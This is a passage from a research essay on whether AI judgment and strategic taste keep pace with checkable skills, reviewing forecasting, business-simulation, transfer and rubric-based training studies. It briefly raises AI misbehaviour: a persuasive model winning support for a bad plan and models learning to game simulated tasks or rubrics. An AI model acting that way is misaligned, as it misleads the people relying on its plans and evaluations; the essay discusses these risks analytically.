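| Institute's baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price exactly | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none demonstrably beat it once Dominus corrected for the number of tests. The superforecasters also saw prices, so the case for parity still holds, but most entries' scores are poor evidence of independent skill. The baseline models also had no access to news, so 51.5 probably understates what a model with a search tool could do without the price.

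The *Financial Times* tested AI, the market and superforecasters on past interest-rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve, with controls against leaks. According to Good Judgment, the AI only matched the market and cited market trackers as a main source in its explanations. Dangerous strategies might require seeing what others have missed, which is hard for a forecaster that relies on the market.

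### From forecasts to decisions

Choosing a strategy requires conditional forecasts. A company considering a price cut, for example, needs to predict what will happen if it cuts prices and what will happen if it doesn't. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on such forecasts about a year ago, the models did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind top superforecasters.

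Even an accurate conditional forecast can lead to a bad decision. Companies often cut prices because demand is already weak, so a price cut may predict falling sales without causing them. The institute is studying this problem with Freeciv, a clone of the strategy game *Civilization*, because researchers can load a saved game, change one decision, and replay it many times.

Forecasts of AI progress have been especially poor. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated its speed every year. He gives the example of summer 2026, when they saw only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. An AI that advises on safety strategy would need to forecast AI progress better than this.

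In one business setting, AI has already beaten people at choosing between options. In a preregistered study, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) asked about 20 models to compare pairs of technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter and predict which would raise more. All 30 projects were still raising money, so nobody could know the results. They gave the same task to 346 experienced managers, and three investors with MBAs ranked all the projects under supervision.

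The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the money raised, compared with 0.45 for the best investor's. Picking the best of 20 models after the fact favours AI, but the average correlation across 19 of them was about 0.51, still higher than any human evaluator's. In a second sample of 26 projects, the models' correlations were slightly lower.

The advantage is less clear in picking the top five projects, the choice an investor would care about most. The five projects that the managers collectively ranked highest raised 85% as much as the true top five, about the same as the better models' picks. The best investor's picks raised 50% of the true top five's total. One project accounted for about two fifths of that total, so picking it mattered more than ordering the rest correctly.

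The study is good evidence that the models are skilled at screening proposals, because it used fresh cases and real outcomes and compared the models with humans. But other people had written the proposals, the models chose among them using standardised summaries, and the models' choices had no effect on what happened next.

### Plans that read well

Readers can rate a plan highly even if it would not work. In *Evaluating the Performance of LLMs in Drafting NIH Data Management Plans* (2026), 21 people compared plans for handling medical research data. They rated plans written by a GPT model significantly higher than plans written by people, and only three of the 21 recognised the GPT text as AI-written. Nobody checked whether following the plans would keep a laboratory's data safe and usable. The study is also weak evidence about strategy, because such plans follow a standard format and do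 not have to succeed against an opponent.

In *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026), human economics papers beat AI-generated ones in 82.9% of comparisons, and the AI had chosen its own policy questions. A small Google model judged the papers, so the result doesn't show what economists or officials would think of them.

Persuasion is a separate skill from planning well, and researchers can measure its effects. A persuasive model could win support for a bad plan. This problem also arises in simulations where a language model plays the other side. In Vending-Bench, an earlier test of running a small business, a simulated supplier could reward an agent for promises that no real supplier would believe.

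### Running a simulated company

To avoid that problem, *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) simulates a software company where almost every outcome follows fixed rules. The agent starts with $1 million and no customers, and tries to have as much cash as possible after 500 days. It sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with large clients. It can't see how satisfied customers are or what they would pay, so it has to infer both from sales records, cancellations and social media. Many costs are immediate, while the benefits come weeks later.

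Each of 16 models had three tries. Only three models ever finished with more money than they started with:

| Player | Best final cash | Bankruptcies in three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $0.07 million | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | $0.03 million | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 |
| Simple fixed rules | $15.8 million | – |

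The newer models' best runs were far better than their predecessors', which is a promising sign that hard-to-verify skills are catching up. But profits compound, so a small difference in skill or luck can make a large difference in cash, and three runs are too few to tell skill from luck. GPT-5.5 had $6.6 million partway through one run. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt around day 190 in two of its three runs. A real company can't rerun its history, so a strategy that succeeds in one run out of three is worth less than its best result suggests.

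The simple rules kept prices fixed, concentrated on a few groups of customers and adjusted capacity to recent use. Chen and colleagues gave them an advantage by searching through many settings in the simulator and reporting the best, whereas each agent had to learn the business as it went. Still, such simple rules beat every model, which suggests that the agents struggled partly because they had trouble sticking to a sound policy. Newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 weren't tested and may do better.

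Two more simulations from early 2026 found weak planning. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models run a startup for a simulated year, and only three consistently finished with more than their starting capital. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), human experts managing a company's finances survived every run and scored nearly twice as much as the best AI agent. That agent ran on a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, so the test may not track general ability well.

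None of these companies faced a determined human rival. The competitor in CEO-Bench responds to the agent's improvements, but it follows a formula. Even so, removing it made the task much easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) comes closer by having an agent trade and negotiate with five other AI-run firms for 90 simulated days. The same model runs all five, so a tested agent could profit from that model's habits.

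According to *Business Arena* (2026), real markets have no single correct course of action, but simulations that are easy to score leave out much of what makes business difficult. As with other scored tasks, developers could also train a model on the simulation, and it might then run the simulated company well but an unfamiliar one badly.

### A fair contest

Much stronger evidence would come from a preregistered contest on real decisions still to be made, such as where a chain should open its next shop or how a city should reduce traffic deaths. AI systems and experienced teams would get the same documents and the same time. Experts would rate the plans without knowing who wrote them, and organisations would then carry them out. Comparing the ratings with the results would show how far to trust such ratings in future, since an AI could win on ratings by writing plans that experts like but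 that don't produce better results. Including last year's models would show how fast the results were improving.

Each place can try only one strategy, so the organisers would have to assign strategies at random across many similar cases, which is expensive. If shops' profits typically differ from the average by 50% and a better strategy raises profits by 10%, the contest would need nearly 400 shops for each strategy to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

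Contests against opponents, such as negotiations and wargames, are easier to repeat. The opponents should be skilled people who can study the AI's earlier games and return with new tactics. If the AI kept winning after they had looked for its weaknesses, that would be much better evidence of strategic skill than a win in the first match.

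## Does training on mathematics and code improve judgment elsewhere?

Field trials with hundreds of shops and matches against skilled people are far too slow to use as training data. Developers wouldn't need them if skill gained on checkable problems carried over to judgment, an effect researchers call transfer. If transfer is strong, progress in mathematics and code also improves judgment without anyone having to build a checker for it, so the gap between checkable skills and judgment provides little buffer time.

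In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner asked where else developers can automatically grade answers to hard problems, and how far gains in automatically graded areas will carry over to other tasks. She thought the answer to at least one of these questions had to be favorable for AI to keep advancing rapidly.

She guessed that automatic grading would reach a few more domains but still cover only a small part of what people want from AI. Skills learned in those domains would then transfer well enough for a model to learn most other work from hundreds or thousands of hand-picked examples. She didn't know whether a set of examples could cover something as broad as being a personal assistant or only something as narrow as booking a flight. On this view, mathematics training might not improve a model's strategies until the model gets a little practice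 at strategy, so a test given right after the mathematics training would miss the benefit.

We can rarely tell from a finished product how much training on mathematics and code improved its other skills. OpenAI said it trained Deep Research, its web-research agent, with reinforcement learning on new browsing tasks. Toner points out that OpenAI may have found a way to grade web research on a large scale, or the model may have needed only a little extra training because it had already practiced so much mathematics and code.

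### How practice on problems could help or harm judgment

The argument for transfer is that training on mathematics and code teaches habits that are useful elsewhere. Toner lists noticing a mistake, going back to try again, and breaking a problem into parts. She adds that even before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, more code in the pretraining data improved results on other problems that require logical thinking. Someone choosing a site for a shop could use these habits by estimating rent, staffing and sales separately and noticing when the estimates conflict.

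But a model can only correct mistakes it recognises. A contradiction reveals an error in algebra, whereas a business plan can be consistent and still be wrong about what customers want. A model could therefore learn to check its work without learning to recognise a bad plan.

Automatic checks can also encourage overconfidence. If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a model with a 20% chance of being right averages 0.2 by answering and 0 by abstaining. A wrong answer also scores the same however confidently it is stated, whereas the Brier score would penalise false certainty.

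Some of what transfers may be style. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* that reinforcement learning on mathematics made a model more likely to use words such as "but" and "so". These words often accompany real checking, but a model can also write them before a conclusion it would have reached anyway, and a human grader may mistake that for careful thought.

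Training may narrow a model's approach as well. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, describe an answer as two steps, in which the model picks a strategy and then carries it out. Reinforcement learning changes how much the model favours each strategy on the training problems, and the change spreads to other problems that the model represents in a similar way. With one training problem, their result says that the chance of using a strategy on a new problem is proportional to

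old chance on the new problem × (chance on the training problem after training ÷ chance before)^c

where c measures how much the two problems overlap and is 0 if they are unrelated.

Suppose training on a mathematics problem raises the chance that a model calculates straight away from 30% to 90%, and lowers the chance that it first questions the premises from 70% to 10%. On a business question, before training, the model calculated straight away 40% of the time and questioned the premises first 60% of the time. If c is 0.5, the new weights are 0.4 × √3 = 0.69 and 0.6 × √(1/7) = 0.23, so the model now questions the premises first 0.23 / (0.69 + 0.23) = 25% of the time. This helps if the question is sound but makes the model worse at spotting a bad question.

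Cheng and colleagues saw some of this narrowing. They had a model answer 240 questions 16 times each, both before and after mathematics training. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. However, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy missing from the 16 earlier answers, so training also brought out approaches the model had rarely or never used.

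### What happens when researchers train only on mathematics

Huan and colleagues ran a controlled test on Qwen3-14B-Base, a fairly small open model. Some copies went through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions, here written by a larger Qwen model. Another copy had reinforcement learning on the same mathematics problems, with a reward for each correct final answer. These are the average scores, with the stronger of the two fine-tuned copies in the middle:

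| Group of four tests | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores behind it average 51.0.)

Reinforcement learning improved results in all three groups, while supervised fine-tuning badly damaged results in the last. That group covers conversation, common sense about time, following instructions and spotting false statements. Huan and colleagues found a similar difference among more than 20 existing open models. Most models that did well at mathematics failed to transfer their gains to other tasks, but those trained with reinforcement learning consistently transferred more.

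The transfer score is the average relative gain on other tests divided by the average relative gain in mathematics. Reinforcement learning scored 79.6% on other reasoning, but nearly all of that came from one planning test, ACPBench, where the model's score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. ACPBench uses yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, so 10.7 is worse than guessing, and the untrained model was probably giving answers in a form the grader couldn't read. Both fine-tuned copies also improved, to about 69.

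Without ACPBench, the measure falls to about 15%. The trained model gained 15 points on graduate-level science questions, 11 on programming and fewer than 3 on medical exams, compared with 26 in mathematics. The training did improve performance in other subjects, but the benefit seems to shrink as the subject gets further from mathematics.

Answer format may also explain part of the drop in scores after supervised fine-tuning. On the test of spotting false statements, the score in the table's middle column fell from 35.7 to 2.3, which is hard to explain unless the model had stopped answering in the required form. The model's instruction-following score also fell, from 69.2 to 42.3, which fits that explanation.

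Reinforcement learning probably does less damage because the model learns from its own attempts instead of copying another model's text. Huan and colleagues measured how far each kind of training shifted the model's internal activity on mathematics problems. The shift was 8.5 for reinforcement learning, compared with 19.2 and 21.4 for the two versions of supervised fine-tuning.

However, the advantage doesn't guarantee transfer. Cheng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tests one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its coding, but not every other skill. Supervised fine-tuning made Gemma worse on every test outside mathematics, while Qwen lost much of its earlier ability but gained on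 some tests of knowledge and planning.

Cheng and colleagues attribute Gemma's larger losses under supervised fine-tuning partly to the worked solutions, which came from a Qwen model and suited Qwen better. For reinforcement learning, the starting points may also matter, because this version of Gemma had already learned to follow instructions and could gain few points just by answering in the right format. Since identical training data produced opposite results, it is risky to predict the effect on one company's models from an experiment on another's.

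Transfer is also hard to predict within a single model. Cheng and colleagues fitted curves to the first 200 steps of Qwen's training and extended them to step 350. The predictions were accurate for mathematics but less reliable for coding and planning.

Training also changed the range of problems a model could solve given many tries. In mathematics, the trained models were usually right more often on the first try but solved fewer problems than the untrained ones when allowed 1,024 tries. On BoxNet, a task the untrained Qwen rarely solved, mathematics training raised success from 3.8% to 9.9% on the first try and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 tries. A loss of variety would matter for research, where a model can partly make up for poor taste by producing many different ideas.

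All these experiments used small models and tests with answer keys or automatic scoring. None involved choosing a research project or finding the flaw in a strategy. They are decent evidence that practice on mathematics helps with some other checkable problems, but very weak evidence about judgment.

### Did everything speed up when reasoning models arrived?

If training on mathematics and code improved most other skills, the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 should have accelerated progress broadly. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looks for an acceleration on four measures: METR's time horizon, the Epoch Capabilities Index, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checked how well each predicted later results, mainly over the following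 six months.

Progress had sped up on three of the measures. Two straight lines described it best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line through the whole period predicted best.

Epoch AI warns that the three measures that accelerated are concentrated in programming and mathematics, which are easy to check and had been targeted by companies, so progress on harder-to-verify tasks may not have sped up as much. It also can't attribute the acceleration to reinforcement learning alone, because companies began using more computing power per answer at about the same time. Several other accelerating curves fit the data almost as well, so the exact growth rate is uncertain. The WeirdML result is also uncertain because there was only about a year of data from before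 reasoning models.

A program also scores WeirdML, so a lack of easy checking can't explain the exception. Models get only five attempts to submit working code, without external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on such restrictive conditions. The result also fits Greenblatt's point that easy checks help a model while it works, since five attempts leave little room to test and fix code. If the gains from reinforcement learning shrink when a coding task limits retries, they may shrink further where the model can't tell whether an attempt worked.

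The acceleration also came at different times for different companies. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 break in Epoch's index came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models roughly doubled their pace of improvement only in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects this is because Anthropic started large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later.

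Researchers could use that delay to test for transfer. If this training improves judgment, OpenAI's models should have improved faster than Anthropic's at judgment tasks from late 2024, and Anthropic's should have started catching up a year later. Researchers could give both companies' older models the same arguments and research proposals to judge, if those models are still available. Other differences between the companies would complicate the comparison, but a lead that appeared and shrank on that schedule would be hard to explain without transfer.

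### Does taste come from pretraining?

Greenblatt's explanation for AI's poor taste is that taste comes mainly from pretraining or from practice in the same domain, so in domains without such practice it would improve two to three times more slowly than AI overall. Pretraining text contains many examples of human judgment, such as reviews of papers, arguments over software designs and accounts of failed projects. If he is right, practising proofs won't make a model much better at choosing a business strategy.

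His evidence is mostly his own experience. When he tried to automate small AI safety projects, the AI's poor judgment was the biggest obstacle. He often got around it by having the AI work more thoroughly, which meant doing more low-value work. He thought pretraining might advance especially fast in 2026, in which case these weaknesses in judgment and taste could shrink rapidly.

His estimate of pretraining's speed agrees with later data on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, compared 19 reasoning models with their base models, which had only been through pretraining. Among models with equally good pretraining, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index still rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of the progress came from something other than pretraining. The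 remaining 48% would mean that pretraining improved about half as fast as the models overall, though Ivanov's margin of error runs from 1.5 to 4 times slower.

Ivanov measured pretraining by its loss, which is low when a model predicts unseen text well:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(each fragment, given the text before it)

In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of its base models, measured on the company's own code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and had reached about 0.76 when a model began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If these losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next fragment of text rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

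Cotra and Denain calculated for METR that pretraining loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then, or 7.1 times as fast (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). METR later put the speedup at four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly.

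If taste depended only on loss, improvement that used to take a year would now take OpenAI less than two months, and much of the expected buffer time would disappear. That conclusion depends on how closely ability follows loss.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, believes it follows closely. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that the other methods in modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks loss misses much of what makes models capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning stage at all. Four older OpenAI models show how large the omission can be. The scores, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) takes from Kaplan's article, are on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index:

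| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Going from GPT-4o to o3 added 22 index points with almost no change in loss, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Better pretraining gave GPT-4.5 only 10 points. But such indexes rely heavily on checkable tests, so the comparison doesn't show which model has better judgment. Greenblatt's account implies that GPT-4.5, despite its lower score, should be better than o3 at judging arguments or proposals in fields where neither model had practised. If o3 did better, transfer would look more important.

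The older part of OpenAI's record is useful because pretraining barely improved during it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar loss despite being almost three years apart. Over roughly that period, OpenAI's models went from leaving out the hard parts of the digit-debate experiment to reproducing it in most attempts, so they clearly learned something that loss doesn't measure. However, the experiment was largely a coding task, so coding practice would explain the gain without any transfer.

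More recent evidence of better judgment fits both explanations. METR's rating of models' evaluation designs rose during a year when companies were improving both pretraining and reinforcement learning. OpenAI's researchers credited AI with helping to find key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra but not for GPT-6 Astra. That order fits the pretraining explanation, but the evidence is only people's recollections of two models.

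### Why the fall in loss may not mean a leap in judgment

Techkoll reports that the acceleration in loss hasn't yet appeared in broad measures of ability, including Epoch's index and METR's. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra text while working on an answer, and that OpenAI's models have varied in how much they rely on this ability versus a strong base model.

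The discrepancy can be estimated roughly from GPT-4.5, which had 0.028 less loss than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher, or about 360 points per unit of loss. At that rate, the old pace of loss reduction, 0.022 a year, would add 8 points a year, about half of the 16.6 points a year that the best models overall were gaining on Epoch's index. The new pace would add 56 points a year, a jump that should have been obvious. This conversion rate rests on only one pair of models, and the two indexes may not use quite the same scale, but the relation between loss and measured ability seems to have changed.

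Part of the fall in loss may also be specific to the test. OpenAI used a small amount of text, all from its own code, so a model trained on more code could improve on the test without learning much about anything else. Mowshowitz adds that the models split text into fragments in different ways, which can distort comparisons over time. Ivanov found that it made little difference whether loss was measured on web text or on code, which makes the first problem somewhat less worrying, although his models came from other companies.

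The pace may not last, either. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the benefit of two years' research at once, starting with a model from around March 2026. If so, the recent rapid progress comes from a company catching up, and it would be a mistake to extrapolate it for years. But even a one-off jump should improve taste if taste comes from pretraining, so Greenblatt's account predicts a clear difference in judgment between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 whether or not the fast pace continues. If careful tests found no difference, that would be strong evidence against his account.

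### An experiment to separate transfer from better pretraining

Comparing one released model with the next can't show whether training on mathematics and code improves judgment elsewhere, because companies change pretraining and reinforcement learning together. Researchers need to vary them separately, as Patel and Han (2026) did for two parts of pretraining, model design and data, in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They combined the public model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public training data of each year, and found that better data had improved efficiency 12-fold and better designs 3.7-fold.

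A similar grid would work here. A developer would take an older base model and a newer one with much lower loss, and teach copies of both to answer in the required format, so that nobody mistakes better formatting for better judgment. Half the copies would then get identical reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. All of them would judge arguments, forecasts and research proposals from fields outside that training, with the same limit on the length of their answers. These invented scores show three possible results:

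| Explanation | Older base | Older base, with maths and code | Newer base | Newer base, with maths and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment comes from pretraining | 60% | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| Judgment transfers from maths and code | 60% | 70% | 60% | 70% |
| Better pretraining makes transfer stronger | 60% | 62% | 65% | 75% |

The bottom row would be the most worrying for buffer time. Small or older models would show hardly any transfer, so people could conclude that judgment was safely behind just before the same mathematics training became much more useful on a stronger base model. Outsiders could also learn less from running the experiment on small open models.

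The test would need a fair number of questions. With 1,500 questions per copy, the margin of error on the difference between two copies is about 3.4 points. To identify the bottom row, researchers must compare the 2-point gain with the 10-point gain, which has a margin of nearly 5 points.

Newer pretraining data may contain text written by reasoning models, so a base model could gain some of the benefits of reinforcement learning from pretraining. Training another copy of the newer base model without that text would show how much this matters. To test Toner's guess, the developer could then give every copy a few hundred examples of good judgment in an unfamiliar field and see whether the copies with mathematics and code training learn faster.

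## Can reinforcement learning work without an automatic checker?

If practice on mathematics and code does little for judgment, developers can still try to train judgment directly. They can either convert a fuzzy task into one that a program can check, or have a second model grade the work and use its grades as the reward. So far, conversion has worked best in mathematical proof.

### Turning proofs into code

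An answer key is enough to check a competition problem with a numerical answer, but an expert has to follow every step of a proof, which can run to many pages. Lean, a program released in 2013, can do this checking once someone has rewritten the proof as code. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains that this relieves a "trust bottleneck", because no researcher can personally verify every result.

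The proof checker Lean can check, for example, a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. An even number is 2 times a whole number, so the two numbers can be written as 2k and 2m, and their sum as 2(k + m). Lean accepts each line only if it follows from the definitions and the earlier lines. If the proof gave the sum as 2km by mistake, Lean would reject it. The check gives the same result every time, so a developer can use it to reward a model's attempts.

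Models can now do the rewriting as well. AxiomProver, a tool from the start-up Axiom, translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean and develops a proof, and a separate checker verifies every step. According to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026), the tool has sometimes gone from an open research problem to a complete, verified proof in about a day.

In February 2026, OpenAI relied on human judgment to pick the best of a few attempts at some mathematical research problems, as its *first proof submissions* describes. By August, an internal version of its Astra model had solved ten problems in fields from coding theory to lattice cryptography, for roughly $2,000 in computing. The model then wrote a Lean certificate for each argument, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

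In October, OpenAI published results from an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. It had given the model about 4,000 problems and released 722 papers in 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*. Most results took, on average, about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking compute, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026) reports that about 45% of the papers came with machine-checkable proof code.

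That share amounts to roughly 325 papers. For the other 400 or so, an expert still has to read the proof or someone has to formalise it. OpenAI withdrew three papers the day after the release over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). Lean is good at catching that kind of mistake.

Even when a Lean proof is complete, someone has to check that the code states the intended theorem. For example, 3 − 5 equals 0 when Lean subtracts natural numbers, and an author who forgets this may prove something other than what they meant. Lean also can't check whether a paper explains its ideas well or credits earlier work. OpenAI promised to improve the citations and exposition in future releases.

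Most importantly, Lean doesn't check whether a problem is worth solving. It would accept a proof that 48,271 isn't divisible by 5 as readily as a proof of a famous conjecture. OpenAI supplied the 4,000 problems, so although the October release is strong evidence that the model can prove things, it is very weak evidence that the model can tell which things are worth proving.

Few other fields will convert as completely, because conversion requires a precise language for stating claims and agreed rules for deriving one from another. Parts of software and chip design have these, but business strategy lacks both because nobody can write down axioms from which to derive what customers want. Developers can still convert pieces of such work, for example by training a model on the known results of old experiments.

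### Rewards from a list of criteria

Where conversion fails, developers can train on judged quality. The most common method uses a rubric, which Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, define as an explicit set of criteria for assessing a model's output. Many rubrics break quality down into yes-or-no questions, so that the judge decides whether an answer has a feature and doesn't have to decide how good the answer is overall. Training works like this:

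1. An expert or a model writes the criteria for a question and gives each a weight. Desirable features get positive weights and faults get negative ones.
2. The model in training writes several answers.
3. A judge, usually another language model, decides which criteria each answer meets.
4. A program turns these verdicts into a score.
5. The training algorithm makes answers that beat their group's average more probable, and the others less so.

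Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation*, give the usual formula for the score:

score = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights)

Suppose a person who takes a blood thinner asks whether ibuprofen is safe. The rubric gives 3 points for warning about bleeding, 2 for advising the person to ask a pharmacist, and −2 for recommending a dose. An answer that warns about bleeding but also recommends a dose scores (3 − 2)/5 = 0.2. Here it is in a group of four:

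| Answer | Warns about bleeding (3) | Suggests a pharmacist (2) | Recommends a dose (−2) | Score | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Yes | 0.2 | −0.25 |
| B | Yes | Yes | No | 1.0 | +0.55 |
| C | Yes | No | No | 0.6 | +0.15 |
| D | No | Yes | Yes | 0.0 | −0.45 |

Training would make B much more probable and C slightly more. The common version of the algorithm also divides each difference by the spread of scores in the group, so small differences still affect training when the answers are all about equally good.

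Training with a rubric whose only criterion is "the answer is correct" is the same as ordinary training with an automatic check. Adding criteria allows partial credit, so the model can learn from a hard question even when every attempt falls short.

Researchers vary the formula, so scores from different papers aren't comparable. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) raises negative scores to zero. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives credit for avoided faults and divides by the sum of the weights' absolute values, which would give answer A 3/7, or 0.43. The four answers would still rank in the same order.

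The wording of the criteria matters more than the scoring arithmetic. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two criteria for an answer about freezing water. One requires the answer to attribute water's expansion to hydrogen bonding, which a judge can check just by reading. The other requires "a scientifically accurate explanation", which leaves the judge to work out what is accurate. Good criteria therefore contain much of the knowledge needed to answer the question, so they are hard to write for research taste or strategy, where experts often can't say in advance what a good answer contains.

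### Comparing answers and changing the criteria

In *Open Rubric System*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) prefer pairwise comparison, in which the judge sees two answers together, to pointwise scoring, in which each answer is scored separately. Their system identifies how the two answers differ and writes criteria for those differences. The judge then rates one answer against the other on each criterion, from −2 (much worse) to 2 (much better), and a program takes the weighted average. If an answer is much better on a criterion with weight 3 and slightly worse on one with weight 2, it scores (3 × 2 − 2 × 1)/5 = 0.8.

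Comparing every pair among 16 answers would take 120 comparisons. To save computation, the system picks one answer at random and compares the other 15 with it.

Jia and colleagues object to pointwise scores because they must mean the same thing across questions and across calls to the judge. The training algorithm already removes part of this problem, since it only compares answers to the same question. But yes-or-no criteria often give several answers the same score, and a direct comparison can separate them. Pairwise comparison should therefore help most when the answers are all competent and differ subtly, as is increasingly the case with strong models.

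A fixed list of criteria, or rubric, also becomes less useful during training, because a criterion that every answer meets, or that none meets, can't distinguish better answers from worse ones. CoCA, the method in *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric*, changes the criteria as the model trains. For each question, the model writes four answers without seeing the rubric and four with it. Another model then makes a criterion stricter if all eight answers meet it and easier if none do. If only answers written with the rubric meet a criterion, the model can meet it but doesn't do so unprompted, so CoCA trains it to.

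Training with a fixed rubric produced most of the gain, and CoCA's changing criteria added a smaller improvement. Across seven benchmarks in medicine, science and psychology, the average score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, rose from 50.5 to 64.0 with a fixed rubric and to 66.4 with CoCA. On the medical benchmark, CoCA matched the fixed rubric's best result in about half as many training steps.

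### How large and how general are the gains?

Four papers from 2026 give a fair picture of what this kind of training can do: CoCA, QUBRIC, Autorubric and *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The last comes from Ant Group, a Chinese technology company.

| Study | Model trained | Task | Main result | A more independent test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCA | Qwen3-8B | Medicine, science and psychology | 50.5 to 66.4 | Medical gains of 11 to 14 points under three other judges |
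| QUBRIC | Qwen2.5-32B | Following instructions | 71.0 to 76.5 on hard prompts | 4.3 points on narrative puzzles with exact answers |
| Jin and colleagues | Ling-3.0-Flash, 124 billion parameters | Building web applications | 26.9% to 41.3% | 4.5 points on a second benchmark |
| Autorubric | Qwen3-4B | Complex instructions | 0.756 to 0.795 | 0.023 under a second judge, compatible with chance |

The QUBRIC result is the best evidence that reinforcement learning without an automatic checker can improve general abilities. A model trained only on instruction-following questions gained an average of 6.3 points on three benchmarks of legal, moral and narrative reasoning. The narrative puzzles have exact answers, so a lenient judge can't explain the gain there. A comparison model trained on mathematics did no better than the starting model on those benchmarks, which fits the evidence that mathematical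 training transfers weakly to distant tasks. But each result comes from a single run.

QUBRIC also had to turn open-ended questions into specific scenarios, because a question such as "explain machine learning" has too many good answers for a precise rubric. Training on the original questions instead lowered the score on hard prompts from 71.0 to 68.6. Rewriting the questions is a form of partial conversion, and it may remove the vagueness that makes real work hard to judge.

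CoCA's gains were much smaller outside the training dataset. After training on counselling conversations, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 40.1 to 86.5 on unseen conversations from the same dataset, but only from 46.3 to 52.7 on a different psychology benchmark. After medical training, it gained 21 points on the medical benchmark but an average of only about 1 point on three instruction-following benchmarks. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from learning what one type of rubric rewards.

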